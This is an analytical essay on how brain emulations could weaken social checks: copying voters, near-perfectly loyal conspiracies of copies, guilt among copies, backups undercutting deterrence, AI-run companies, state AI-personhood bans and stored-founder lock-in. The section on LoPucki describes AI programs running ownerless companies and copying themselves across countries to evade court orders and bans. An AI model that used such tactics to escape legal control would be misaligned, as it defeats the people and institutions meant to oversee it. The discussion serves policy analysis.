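Suppose a candidate is about to lose by 2,000 votes, and the law gives every emulation a vote. The candidate could win by running 2,001 new copies of a loyal supporter, which at $2 an hour each would cost about $4,000 for each hour the polls are open. Shulman and Bostrom note that ordinary democratic principles would entitle a digital supermajority to political control, including control over property rights and public payments.

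Births can also change an electorate, but much more slowly. Even if a country with 50 million voters received all ten million of Millidge's yearly births, enhanced voters would not match the original 50 million until about 23 years after the programme began. With artificial wombs, a government could even raise the children without parents. But it would have to win several elections among the existing voters first, and the children might not vote as it hoped.

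Bostrom and Shulman write that when somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. In an earlier paper, they test possible rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans. If parents could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, they think states would soon restrict reproduction, perhaps with quotas or by making parents post a bond that covers the child's needs. For an emulation that costs $2 an hour to run, a ten-year bond would be about $175,000. The 2,001 extra voters would then require about $350 million in bonds, which most people trying to rig an election could not afford, though the richest could.

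They also suggest that someone who copies himself might have to share his vote with the copies. If Alice makes 999 copies, each of the thousand Alices would have a thousandth of a vote, so copying would gain her no voting power. Hanson considers giving each emulation votes in proportion to its speed. A thousand copies at human speed would then have 1,000 votes in total, the same as one emulation at 1,000 times human speed. Since speed and copies draw on the same computing budget, nobody would gain votes by splitting into copies. But anyone who bought more computers could still gain votes, while a biological human would have only one, so vote-sharing protects human voters much better.

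It is harder on the copies, because after fifty years of separate life, one of the Alices may have her own job, friends and politics but still only a thousandth of a vote. Bostrom and Shulman hold that neither what a mind runs on nor how it was created should by itself affect its moral status. But they accept that practical reasons can justify unequal legal treatment, for instance to limit the political power of copies that somebody mass-produced illegally. Those copies would be penalised for their maker's offence even though they did not choose to exist, but letting them keep full votes would give the maker what he wanted.

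*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that the list is too anthropomorphic, like an adaptation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where the declaration's basic concepts no longer apply. Vote-sharing is open to that objection because it needs a rule for when a thousand Alices stop being one person (see "Legal identity, responsibility and punishment"). It also restricts only voting, so a million Alices with one vote between them could still staff a campaign, write to every legislator and answer every hostile article within minutes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that campaign-finance laws, which assume that people find it hard to coordinate, may also need revision.

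## Loyalty among copies of one person

Campaign-finance laws and other safeguards rely on people finding it hard to act together. That difficulty is itself a check on wrongdoing, even without a court or police force to enforce it. A general who wants to seize the capital needs officers to pass on his orders, drivers for the trucks and technicians to shut down the phone network. Some will refuse, and others will go along at first, then call a journalist or make a deal with a prosecutor.

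Suppose a conspiracy needs n members, and each has a probability p of leaking it, independently of the others. The secret then survives with probability:

(1 − p)^n

If p is 1% and n is 300, the probability that the secret survives is about 5%. If all 300 always decide alike because they are copies of one person in the same state of mind, the group is as reliable as a single member, and the probability is 99%.

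If one person in 100 would leak a plot, a group of 300 will contain three leakers on average, whether its members are different people or perfect copies of one person. A group of different people will nearly always include at least one leaker, while a group of copies has a 99 in 100 chance of containing none and a 1 in 100 chance of consisting entirely of leakers. Copying a decent person could therefore produce 300 officials who would all refuse an unlawful order, but a plotter would copy someone willing to obey it.

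Many groups would fall between these extremes. Hanson expects emulations to copy whole teams together. If 300 emulations are 30 copies of a 10-person team, and all copies of the same person decide alike, they make only 10 independent decisions, and the secret has a 90% chance of being kept.

### How often secrets leak

The 1% is only an illustration. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the real figure from conspiracies that had come to light. He assumed that each member has the same chance p of leaking in any year and that one leak is enough. For a group of constant size N, his probability of exposure within t years is:

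L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The part multiplied by t is the chance that at least one member leaks in a given year, which Grimes uses as the yearly rate of leaks. He took three scandals, assumed each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved for the lowest p that fits.

| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
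| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic testing at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes wanted to refute conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, so he used the lowest rate, which favours the conspirators. Even at that rate, a group that wants at most a 5% chance of exposure over ten years cannot have more than 1,257 members.

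All three rates are far below 1%. At the highest rate, 300 ordinary people would have a 93% chance of keeping a secret for a year, and at the lowest, a 99.9% chance, so replacing them with copies would improve those odds only a little. Copies would matter much more in a larger plot. At the lowest rate, 30,000 different people would have about a 32% chance of keeping a secret for ten years, while 30,000 copies who always decide alike would be almost certain to keep it.

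How much copying weakens this check therefore depends on the true leak rate, for which Grimes's figures are poor evidence. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that they come only from conspiracies that failed to stay secret, since nobody can count the others. That biases the estimate upward, though counting an agency's whole staff as conspirators biases it downward. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thinks that only hundreds, or even tens, of NSA employees may have known about PRISM. If 300 did, the same calculation gives 409 leaks per million people per year, a hundred times Grimes's figure. Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their results openly in medical journals, whereas Edward Snowden took great personal risks to reveal PRISM.

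A reader, nmrqip (2016), also noticed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that when conspirators died off, Grimes's probability of exposure eventually fell, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction*, and his results for groups of constant size did not change.

The yearly rate in the formula behind those results can never exceed one, so a group of any size would take at least about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. In 2016 Grimes estimated that a vaccine conspiracy of some 736,000 people would reach that level in 3.15 years. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) counted in weeks instead and estimated that about 887,000 drug-company employees would reach it in only 45 weeks, at nearly the same leak rate per person. Most of the gap comes from the change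 of unit, which hardly matters for groups of a few hundred.

The criticism most relevant to copies, made by the philosopher M Dentith and cited by Hagen, is that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst exposed fraud in the FBI laboratory but had taken no part in it, Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service, and Snowden discovered a programme that other people ran. Hagen replies that they were at least insiders at the institutions concerned. But an agency staffed entirely by copies of one loyal person would have no insiders except the copies. If copies held only the ten posts involved in planning the crime, an ordinary colleague could still find out.

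Ross (2022) points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that the argument from leaks has little force against small conspiracies that never need new members. Copying extends that exception to large conspiracies, because the workforce can grow while still consisting only of copies of one person. Many plots also need secrecy only until they succeed.

### Why competition might favour self-sacrifice

Shulman argued in his 2010 paper that strong loyalty among copies could arise without anyone plotting to create it, because it would be profitable. People work better when they are rested and interested, so an emulated translator's employer could save her state regularly and pick the file from her best morning. For each short job, the employer could start a copy from that file, let it finish the job, delete it and give the hardware to a fresh copy. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold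 on tasks that take less than about an hour. It would also mean deleting enormous numbers of copies, and a copy who cares mainly about her own survival would rather escape.

The gains from training could be larger because they build up from one round to the next. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies of one person by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next round and delete the rest. It could also test software changes that imitate drugs, surgery or altered genes. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the search is feasible only for a group that can delete the failed copies.

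When emulations compete at wages close to their running costs, a modest advantage in productivity decides which of them can afford a computer. If a self-concerned emulation produces $2 worth of work an hour and costs $2 to run, while a member of a self-sacrificing group produces $3 worth on the same machine, the group can outbid her for it. Such groups, which Shulman calls superorganisms, could become the majority in an unregulated market even if nobody wanted them to.

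Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. On that view, a copy who is deleted and replaced by one saved the night before loses only a day's memories. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought he dies. Shulman admits that the question was about a single successor, not copies running side by side.

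Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an emulation who cares only about her own successors has a reason to make them loyal to one another. If A makes B and C and cares about them equally, she will usually like the result best if B and C care equally about each other.

This part of the argument is weaker than the part about productivity, because people who accept deletion in a thought experiment may change their minds in the last ten minutes before it happens. But employers would need to find only a few suitable people, since they could copy each of them without limit.

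### Uniform armies and joint inspectors

The same methods could produce loyal officials. A government could put copies of a candidate through psychological tests and staged temptations, and monitor their software while they decided. If the copies behaved well, it would start its officers from the same file. The file holds no memory of the tests, so an officer who later faced a real temptation could not recognise it from them. Long service might still change an officer's values, so each copy would agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced by a fresh one. In the leak model, testing lowers p, and replacement keeps the copies from becoming independent of one another.

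A ruler could staff an army, a police force and a civil service with copies of one saved brain emulation. With enough hardware, there might be one copy for each of the other residents. Shulman observes that such copies could be used to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state. A dictator with human soldiers has to worry that some will refuse to fire on a crowd, but a ruler with copies would have tested beforehand whether the emulation would do it.

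Deterrence between states might weaken too. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy completely but bring retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could treat the losses as routine deletion and replace them once it had built new hardware.

Shulman also worried about a world that nobody rules. If every lineage had to adopt any change that raised output, even one that risked insanity or altered values, the population might eventually lose what earlier humans and emulations cared about. To prevent this, rival powers would have to agree on limits and check that everyone kept to them, and he thought superorganisms could do that unusually well.

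Inspections usually fail because inspectors looking for violations also see military secrets. Shulman proposed using joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side's ruling lineage, running inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Each inspector could report a violation independently. Messages would be public and too short to hide a code in. Regularly restoring the team to a saved state would make it forget whatever else it had seen.

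Enough agreements of this kind could produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, an authority strong enough to overrule any challenger. A singleton with bad values would be a catastrophe, so Shulman recommended choosing and testing the earliest emulations very carefully. The inspection scheme also assumes that each side can trust the chips that run the program, which publishing the program's code does not guarantee.

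### Hanson's reply

Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias, *Shulman On Superorgs*, separates a general claim, that evolution favours ever larger groups with shared values, from a narrower one about emulations. He suspects that the general claim treats values as a small file that can be installed throughout a large system with almost no effort. Species and human organisations have not worked that way. Values are more alike within one brain than across a family, and within a firm than across a nation.

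One of Hanson's reasons is that the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and their values may change too. Detecting and correcting the differences may take a lot of resources. Another is that shared values do not guarantee coordinated action, since two officials who want the same thing can still send all the supplies to one town and none to the next. Hanson concludes that shared values would at most make organisations somewhat larger than they are now, far short of covering the world.

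About emulations in particular, he argues that relying on brief copies of a single version would hold back innovation. If one copy spends five years on tax law and another spends five years on shipping, there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. A group that keeps only one version must use a generalist who is worse at each job than a specialist. He adds that evolution has long shaped human minds for loyal teams, and that pushing them further towards a "borg" would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

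Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade can deliver most of the gains Shulman describes. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and nobody needed to make them devoted to their more efficient neighbours. An emulation could agree before copying that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. Such agreements favour people who accept these terms peacefully, which is a much weaker trait than devotion to a group. Superorganisms would need property rights anyway to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying those rights among copies of one person would require little more.

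The two agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a short task. He also grants, in a note added to the post, that everyone in one line of work may be a copy of the same highly trained person, and that such copies will coordinate "a bit better". They disagree about how large a group can grow before the burden of keeping its values aligned outweighs the benefit, and about whether copies would accept deletion out of loyalty or because they had agreed to it.

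Hanson has the better evidence on size, because firms and nations exist, while superorganisms are hypothetical. But no firm has ever been able to test one employee thoroughly and then hire ten thousand copies of her. Someone would also have to enforce Hanson's deletion contracts against copies who change their minds, and Shulman suspected that these police would themselves have to be a superorganism.

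The leak check can fail in groups much too small to cover the world. An accounts department of 300 copies, well within the scale Hanson allows, could hide a fraud from the rest of the company. Another post on Overcoming Bias predicts that emulation societies will be wary of copy clans that cooperate too strongly, much as modern institutions give up the advantages of family clans for flexibility. An employer who does not let brothers audit each other could apply the same rule to copies.

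### How copies drift apart

Suppose 300 copies share a 1% chance of all leaking together, and each also has a separate chance q of leaking because of something that happened only to that copy. The secret survives with probability:

(1 − p) × (1 − q)^n

This is about 73% if q is 0.1% but only 22% if q is 0.5%, so a little independence among the copies restores much of the check.

Copies of a fast emulation would grow different from each other in little calendar time. At 1,000 times human speed, two copies would spend a subjective year apart in less than nine hours. During a month-long plot, they would have about 80 subjective years in which to quarrel, find new friends or regret taking part.

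Resetting the copies prevents this, but it also makes them forget what has happened. The plotter could save a copy that already knows the plan, as Shulman suggests for long jobs, but every change of plan would require a new saved file or a new briefing, leaving evidence that an investigator might find. Frequent resets therefore suit openly assigned work, such as guarding a border, better than a long conspiracy.

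Similarity helps investigators too. What they learn from one copy predicts the others: where she hides money, which lie she tries first, what offer would persuade her to testify. In a human gang, detectives have to work this out for each member separately. If the copies really do decide alike, an offer that wins over one should win over all of them. The predictions get worse as the copies diverge, but by then their loyalty is less certain as well. (How the law should divide the blame is a matter for "Legal identity, responsibility and punishment".)

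Copies still at large could also learn from another copy's arrest, because similar lives offer more relevant lessons. Overcoming Bias' *Help Me Imagine* suggests that copies would want news of one another for this reason, including how many were still with their copies of the same spouse.

### Clones and a single state programme

Three hundred enhanced conspirators from different families and countries would still be separate people. Higher intelligence might make each of them less careless, which would lower p, but it would not give them common memories or a reason to agree about politics or about whom to betray.

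Cloning would remove the genetic differences. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* imagines clans of clones who guard valuable trade secrets and learn from each other's health, preferences and mistakes. A clan like that might be very loyal. But a clone starts life as a baby, without the memories or commitments of the person cloned. Shulman's proposal for emulations, to test one for loyalty and then make many copies of it, would therefore not work with clones.

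A state could also reduce disagreement without cloning, by selecting all the embryos for the same traits and raising the children in the same boarding schools. If this cut each graduate's chance of leaking a secret from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that 300 of them would all keep it would rise from 5% to 74%. They would still decide separately, so a single graduate who lost faith could expose the rest. The government would not know whether the upbringing had worked until the first children grew up, and by then many younger children would be in the same schools (see "How enhanced humans could escape checks" for what state control of enhancement could do).

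## Legal identity, responsibility and punishment

If a biologically enhanced person embezzles money, prosecutors can charge her as they would charge anyone else. However many of her genes someone chose, she has had a birth certificate since infancy and has one face and one set of fingerprints. Prison also confines her completely because, unlike an emulation, she cannot have copies that remain free.

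Much of the law depends on people having one body and one continuous life. A witness can say where she was on Friday night because she was in only one place. When a programmer signs a contract to work forty hours a week, her employer knows who owes the hours. A four-year prison sentence takes four years from a life that has perhaps fifty left. A court can divide a dead person's property among the heirs because death is permanent.

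If a programmer who is an emulation signs an employment contract and copies herself the next day, two programmers remember signing it. An ordinary contract does not settle whether they owe forty hours of work in total or eighty, or which of them keeps the salary and the flat and remains married to her husband. If both delete themselves but leave a saved copy, their heirs cannot tell whether they have inherited anything.

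Scanning a donor's brain can cause similar problems. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that an emulation begins as a replica of the donor's personality and then lives separately. They ask whether a donor could withdraw the emulation once it is running, and worry that ethical rules might forbid switching it off.

Hanson wanted emulations to make contracts before copying. These contracts could fill many of these gaps, for instance by settling who keeps the job. But the victim of a fraud is not a party to them, so criminal law needs separate rules.

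### Four suspects and a backup

Ada is an emulated bookkeeper. On Monday she makes a copy, Beth, to help with a backlog. On Wednesday Ada decides to bill a client for work that nobody did. On Thursday she makes another copy, Cleo, and that night stores a backup of herself on a server abroad. On Friday Ada sends the false invoices and collects $1 million. On Saturday she makes one more copy, Dora.

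| | Start of separate existence | Remembers planning the fraud | Remembers committing it | Sent the invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Monday | No | No | No |
| Cleo | Thursday | Yes | No | No |
| Dora | Saturday | Yes | Yes | No |
| Backup | Thursday night (not running) | Yes | No | No |

Police can hold any of the four whose computer they can reach, by seizing the machine or ordering its owner to stop the program. They cannot reach the backup unless the other country's courts cooperate. The backup has done nothing yet, but if somebody starts it on Sunday, it will be Ada as she was on Thursday night, who knows the plan but has no memory of carrying it out.

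Guilt depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) discusses Parfit's case of a machine that scans a man, destroys him and builds him again in two places. Parfit held that the man would be neither of the resulting people, though his relation to each would contain what matters in survival. On this view, if Ada had stopped her program on Saturday and restarted it on two new machines, a court that convicted only the person who committed the fraud would have nobody to convict.

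A court could avoid this by asking who continues Ada's memories and intentions, instead of who is Ada. But Kent warns that scientists may one day discover further facts about identity that many people find persuasive. He notes that before anyone knew about DNA, a man who acted as a child's father and whom everyone treated as the father was the father. Courts later had genetic evidence to consider as well. Judges in the first emulation cases would have to rule without knowing whether scientists would make a similar discovery about identity.

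### Three rules for guilt

The rule closest to present law would convict only the copy that committed the fraud, so Ada would be guilty and the other three would go free. But a program usually changes computers by copying itself to the new machine and deleting the old version. If Ada deletes herself on Sunday, Dora is left, with a full memory of the fraud and the password to the money. A rule that clears Dora would let any emulation escape conviction by changing servers.

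The threat of punishment would not deter temporary copies, because they would end before they could be tried. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) describes the same problem with companies run by AI. One company could avoid responsibility for an illegal job by setting up a legally separate company to carry it out and then letting that company dissolve.

This rule would at least give prosecutors a very good witness, because Dora remembers everything Ada was thinking on Friday. In many countries a suspect may refuse to testify against herself, but Dora could not use this right if she is legally a different person who cannot be guilty of the fraud. To keep Dora from testifying, Ada would have to destroy or hide her. If Ada had already deleted herself, there would be no one to put on trial.

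A broader rule would assign guilt to every copy started after the intent formed on Wednesday, including Dora, Cleo and the backup if anyone starts it. Ada could then no longer plan a crime and make a legally innocent copy to carry on after her arrest. But the rule would convict Cleo even if she lost her nerve on Friday morning and telephoned the client, whereas a person who plans a burglary and stays at home has not committed burglary. A conspiracy charge would not clearly fit either, because conspiracy normally requires an agreement with somebody else, and Cleo began life with the plan already in her head.

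Prosecutors would also have to prove when the intent formed, and people often drift into fraud without a moment of decision. A patient fraudster could save a file every New Year's Day and leave stolen money where a copy restored from that file would find it. The restored copy would have the money but be innocent under this rule.

The rule works better if guilt passes only to copies made after the offence. Dora is then guilty and Cleo is not, and changing servers no longer helps the offender. Sentencing is still difficult when there are many copies. If Ada makes 999 copies on Saturday, all for honest work, and the court gives each of the thousand a four-year sentence, one fraud leads to 4,000 years in prison. If the court divides the four years among them, each serves about 35 hours, and every criminal has a reason to make copies before the trial.

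Kent's paper considers a question close to whether a thousand identical sentences are a thousand times as harsh as one, although he writes about the value of lives, not guilt. He imagines a choice between emulating the same life of one person, Alice, N times and emulating N different people once each. Every emulation runs on an isolated computer and affects nobody outside. The view he calls replication futility holds that the extra Alices add nothing of value. A milder view, replication inferiority, holds that they add less than different people would. Kent is drawn to the milder view but does not claim to have a satisfactory answer. He argues that small differences, such as a briefly altered shade in one copy's vision, could not change the value much.

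If futility applies to suffering too, a thousand Adas spending identical days in identical cells would suffer little more in total than one. But real prisoners would have had different cellmates, lawyers and quarrels by the time of the trial, so they would no longer be identical, while Kent's emulations never meet anyone from outside. He also points out that treating similar lives as nearly one life requires a way to measure how different two lives are, and a threshold for "sufficiently similar". There is no agreed measure, though a court would need one to divide a sentence among copies, as would a legislature to divide a vote among a thousand Alices.

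Joint liability makes all four copies, including Beth, answer for the fraud, so a court doesn't have to work out who did what. Each copy then has a reason to watch the others, and Beth knows Ada's habits better than any of Ada's auditors do. Partners in some firms already answer for one another's debts. But applying joint liability to crimes would imprison Beth for a plan that Ada made after Beth was created. Somebody who stole Beth's file could also run it, force the stolen copy to commit crimes and leave Beth to serve the sentence.

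Joint guilt would also discourage reporting. A copy who reported a fraud would convict herself, which could easily lower each copy's separate chance of leaking. In a large group, even a small drop in that chance makes a secret much safer. Immunity for the first copy to come forward would remove much of this problem.

The rules fail less badly if the law separates guilt from compensation. Guilt could follow memory of the act, so Ada and Dora would both stand trial. Compensation could come from a bond or insurance policy that every emulation must buy before copying, like the bond for a copy's upkeep that Shulman and Bostrom considered. Courts could also take the stolen money from whoever holds it, innocent or not, so the New Year's file would no longer protect it. These measures don't settle how to sentence a thousand copies like Dora.

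### Backups, logs and deterrence

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out a way of thinking about crime as a gamble. In its simplest form, an offence is deterred when:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain

Suppose a human bookkeeper could steal $1 million and hide it where no court will find it. She has a 30% chance of being caught, and she would pay $4 million to avoid prison and the end of her career. The expected penalty is 0.3 × $4 million = $1.2 million, so she does not steal the money.

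Ada's backup changes the penalty. If the authorities find and destroy it, she loses as much as the human would. If they do not, a restored Ada loses only a few days of memories and her old job, which she values at $200,000. With a 25% chance that they find it, her penalty is:

0.25 × $4 million + 0.75 × $0.2 million = $1.15 million

Multiplied by the same 30% chance of being caught, that is $345,000, far less than the gain.

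Copying can also reduce the chance of conviction. Ada, Beth, Cleo and Dora know the same passwords and write in the same style. If the evidence shows only that one of the four sent the invoices, each has a 25% chance of being the culprit, and no court should convict on that. Identical twins cause a mild version of this problem today, because a standard DNA test usually cannot tell them apart.

Computers can also keep much better records than offices do. A log can show which program was running on which machine when the invoices went out, and the law could require each copy to sign its messages with its own digital key. An independent party would have to store the logs, since the owner of the hardware might be involved in the fraud. The table shows what happens if good logs raise the chance of being caught to 90%.

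| Situation | Chance of being caught | Penalty | Expected penalty | Enough to deter a $1 million theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human bookkeeper | 30% | $4 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
| Emulation with a backup abroad | 30% | $1.15 million | $345,000 | No |
| The same emulation, with good logs | 90% | $1.15 million | $1.035 million | Barely |
| Backup certain to survive, good logs | 90% | $200,000 | $180,000 | No |
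| Backup certain to survive, good logs, court recovers the money | 90% | $1.2 million | $1.08 million | Yes |

Logs can raise the chance of catching a thief to 100% at most, so no amount of surveillance will deter a theft if the penalty is smaller than the gain. Recovering the money helps so much because the thief then loses the whole gain on top of the penalty. This works for fraud but not for murder or sabotage, where there is nothing to recover.

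The size of the penalty also depends on whether Ada believes a restored backup would be her. If she thinks it would be somebody else, she faces the full $4 million even with a backup. An emulation persuaded by Parfit's view of personal identity might be less frightened of deletion. The threat would be least effective at deterring the self-sacrificing emulations that Shulman expected competition to favour.

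Prison sentences would also need new rules. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a four-year sentence would last 4,000 subjective years, far longer than the few centuries Hanson expects her mind to stay useful. If the court counted four subjective years instead, she would be free after 35 hours. If the prison paused her program for four calendar years, she would experience no time at all, though her job would be gone and her friends would have moved on (see "Controls that only software allows"). Fines are simple to calculate but may be hard to collect. Where wages have fallen close to running costs, an emulation has almost no money to take, so victims would have to seek compensation from her employer or owner.

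### Companies without people

Ada's foreign backup is a small example of a strategy that LoPucki (2018) worked out for AI. *Algorithmic Entities* examines companies controlled by a program with no human in charge. Legally, a program is property, so it cannot own anything or sign a contract. A company can do both, so a program that makes all of a company's decisions can do both in practice.

LoPucki builds on a method that the legal scholar Shawn Bayern devised. A founder sets up two limited liability companies whose rules give every decision to the program, makes each company the only member of the other and then resigns from both. LoPucki tested part of the idea in Delaware, where he filed a certificate for a corporation that would have no board of directors and would be managed by another company. The state accepted it, which suggests that a corporation can do without human directors but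 does not show that a judge would uphold a company with no human behind it. Bayern later addressed the objection that he had misread the company statutes, in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019).

A program like this could copy itself to evade legal action. It could start a copy in a new country and dissolve the company in the old one, whereas a human owner would have to move house. It could keep copies in three countries, so that a court order closing one company would leave two others. Copies could also cooperate without making an agreement, because each can predict the others by examining its own code. That would matter where prosecutors have to prove an agreement.

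LoPucki also describes a way to hedge. Suppose ten countries are each considering a ban and each has a 90% chance of adopting it. A program with a copy in every country can expect one to survive. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

With thirty countries, it would be about 96%. This assumes the countries decide independently, but in practice governments copy each other's laws and sign treaties.

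Some of LoPucki's worries apply to AI but not to emulations. He expects programs to lack sympathy unless someone designs it in, and to care about their own survival only as a means to some other goal. A faithful emulation would have the donor's conscience and her fear of losing what she loves. But an emulation could still be replicated, since that requires only that the mind be software. Yampolskiy lists an uploaded human mind among the things that could control such a company.

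An enhanced human could found companies in thirty countries too, but police in any one of them could stop her by arresting her. To avoid that, she would have to recruit other people to run the companies. LoPucki considers this slow and risky, because each recruit needs a motive to cooperate and is hard to assess.

How soon emulations could use these tactics depends on hardware. LoPucki notes that in some places someone can form a company within an hour, or for as little as $70. By the earlier estimate, running one copy of an emulation would currently take nearly $6 million worth of chips. LoPucki concedes that a government can seize whatever a company keeps on its territory, and he assumes without argument that governments would fail to regulate the programs directly. That assumption looks weak while every running copy needs a room full of chips.

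A backup that nobody is running needs storage but no processors, and the 48 terabytes in the earlier estimate would fit on a few hard disks. An emulation could therefore hide its backups long before it could hide working copies, and a hidden backup is enough to reduce the penalty in Becker's condition.

### Software in the statute book

No jurisdiction appears to have a law written for emulations, but several US states have ruled out legal personhood (the capacity to have legal rights and duties) for AI. Some of these laws are worded broadly enough to cover a brain running on a computer. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts such bills in twelve states since 2022. Four have become law, in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026).

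The Utah act forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Its text, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, defines personhood as including obligations as well as rights. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), the Idaho and Utah statutes stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI personhood, although a later legislature could presumably repeal them. Tennessee's act is the most relevant to emulations because, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's summary, it excludes artificial intelligence, "a software program" and any type of machine from the word "person".

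Ohio's bill, still in a House committee in April 2026, would instead cover emulations through its definition of AI. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", and an emulation simulates those functions. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In September a Kentucky legislator proposed another, which would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

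The bills' sponsors do not seem to have had emulations in mind. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on the twelve states' bills, lists religious belief, child safety and keeping humans accountable as the main motives. It adds that many of the bills have nearly the same text and that legislators took little advice from experts on AI or consciousness.

If Ada committed her fraud under a law like Tennessee's, the court might never have to decide which copy was guilty, because a statute that says a person commits fraud by sending false invoices would not apply to software. Police could seize all four copies as evidence, as they would laptops, so she would be easier to stop than a human suspect with rights. But she would be harder to deter, because she would have no legal duties to break and no property to lose.

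Deterrence would then have to work through whoever owns or runs Ada. The Ohio bill aims to abolish the excuse "it wasn't me, the AI did it", as Evans (2025) puts it in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*. An owner who told Ada to send the invoices would be guilty under ordinary law. An owner who knew nothing about them might have to pay the client back, but prosecutors could not easily prove he intended fraud. LoPucki describes the same gap for people who launch a program and give up control of it.

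An AI Frontiers article argues that some legal status might make advanced AI agents easier to hold to account. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue its own goals, so a judge could punish it by cutting off its access to computers. The article acknowledges that nobody knows whether such incentives would work on AI. We have more reason to expect them to work on a faithful emulation, because the person it was copied from spent a lifetime responding to fines, contracts and the opinion of neighbours. The law would give up this way of influencing emulations if it treated them as mere property.

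It may also fail to keep them from running businesses. AI Frontiers points out that the new state laws do not specify whether something that is not a person may run a company. Ada could be property in Tennessee and still control a corporation that owns the server she runs on.

An enhanced human would be a legal person from birth in all of these states, and perhaps earlier. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that the states with laws against AI personhood have also adopted laws declaring that embryos are people. A frozen, edited embryo could therefore have a legal status there that the emulation of an adult would lack.

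## Ageing and death as limits on power

Death removes rulers, owners and leading scientists even if courts and police never catch them doing anything wrong. A woman who buys a newspaper at fifty may run it for thirty-five years. Her opponents can outlast her, because after she dies her children may quarrel, sell their shares or have different politics.

An emulated owner does not have to age, and if her computer burns down, somebody can start her latest backup on another one. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. The same backups that weaken criminal penalties would also protect rulers. An assassin who destroyed an emulated president running at human speed might erase only five minutes of her memory.

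An emulated dictator with a backup would still depend on someone to start it after she died. A security chief who held the only backup could take over the country by not starting it. The dictator could give backups to several rivals instead, but then any of them could start a second copy of her while she was still running.

### Keeping a founder on file

Suppose the newspaper's owner leaves an instruction that it must always support free trade. Eighty years later, the trustees disagree about whether that covers selling advanced computer chips to a hostile country. Without an emulation of her, they would have to guess what she meant, and their own politics would influence the guess. With one, they could start the original file, explain the dispute, hear her ruling and switch her off. Eighty years after that, another board could start the same file and consult her as she was when she wrote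 the instruction.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that methods such as storing minds could keep an institution true to its founders' aims for millions of years. Writing preserves too little to do this, because nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma created by a new technology, whereas a stored mind can answer new questions.

The file itself would be easy to protect. If an institution keeps copies at five sites, each site has a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and staff replace lost copies every January, then the chance of losing all five in one year is:

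0.01^5 = 1 in 10 billion

Over a million years, the chance that accidents destroy every copy adds up to about 1 in 10,000. The calculation treats the accidents as independent, so it does not cover a worldwide catastrophe or someone who sets out to destroy all the copies.

It is harder to stop the founder from changing her mind. Finnveden and colleagues would reset her for each difficult case, much as Shulman would reset officials. Whoever briefs her could still sway the ruling by choosing what to tell her, so Finnveden and colleagues would start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order and compare the answers. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, a sufficiently cautious institution could withhold it from them, or even halt philosophy altogether.

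The institution would also need loyal staff and enough power to defeat challengers, so *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up. The paper claims that they could do this but does not estimate how likely they are to try. They could use the institution to protect democratic voting or a dictator's creed.

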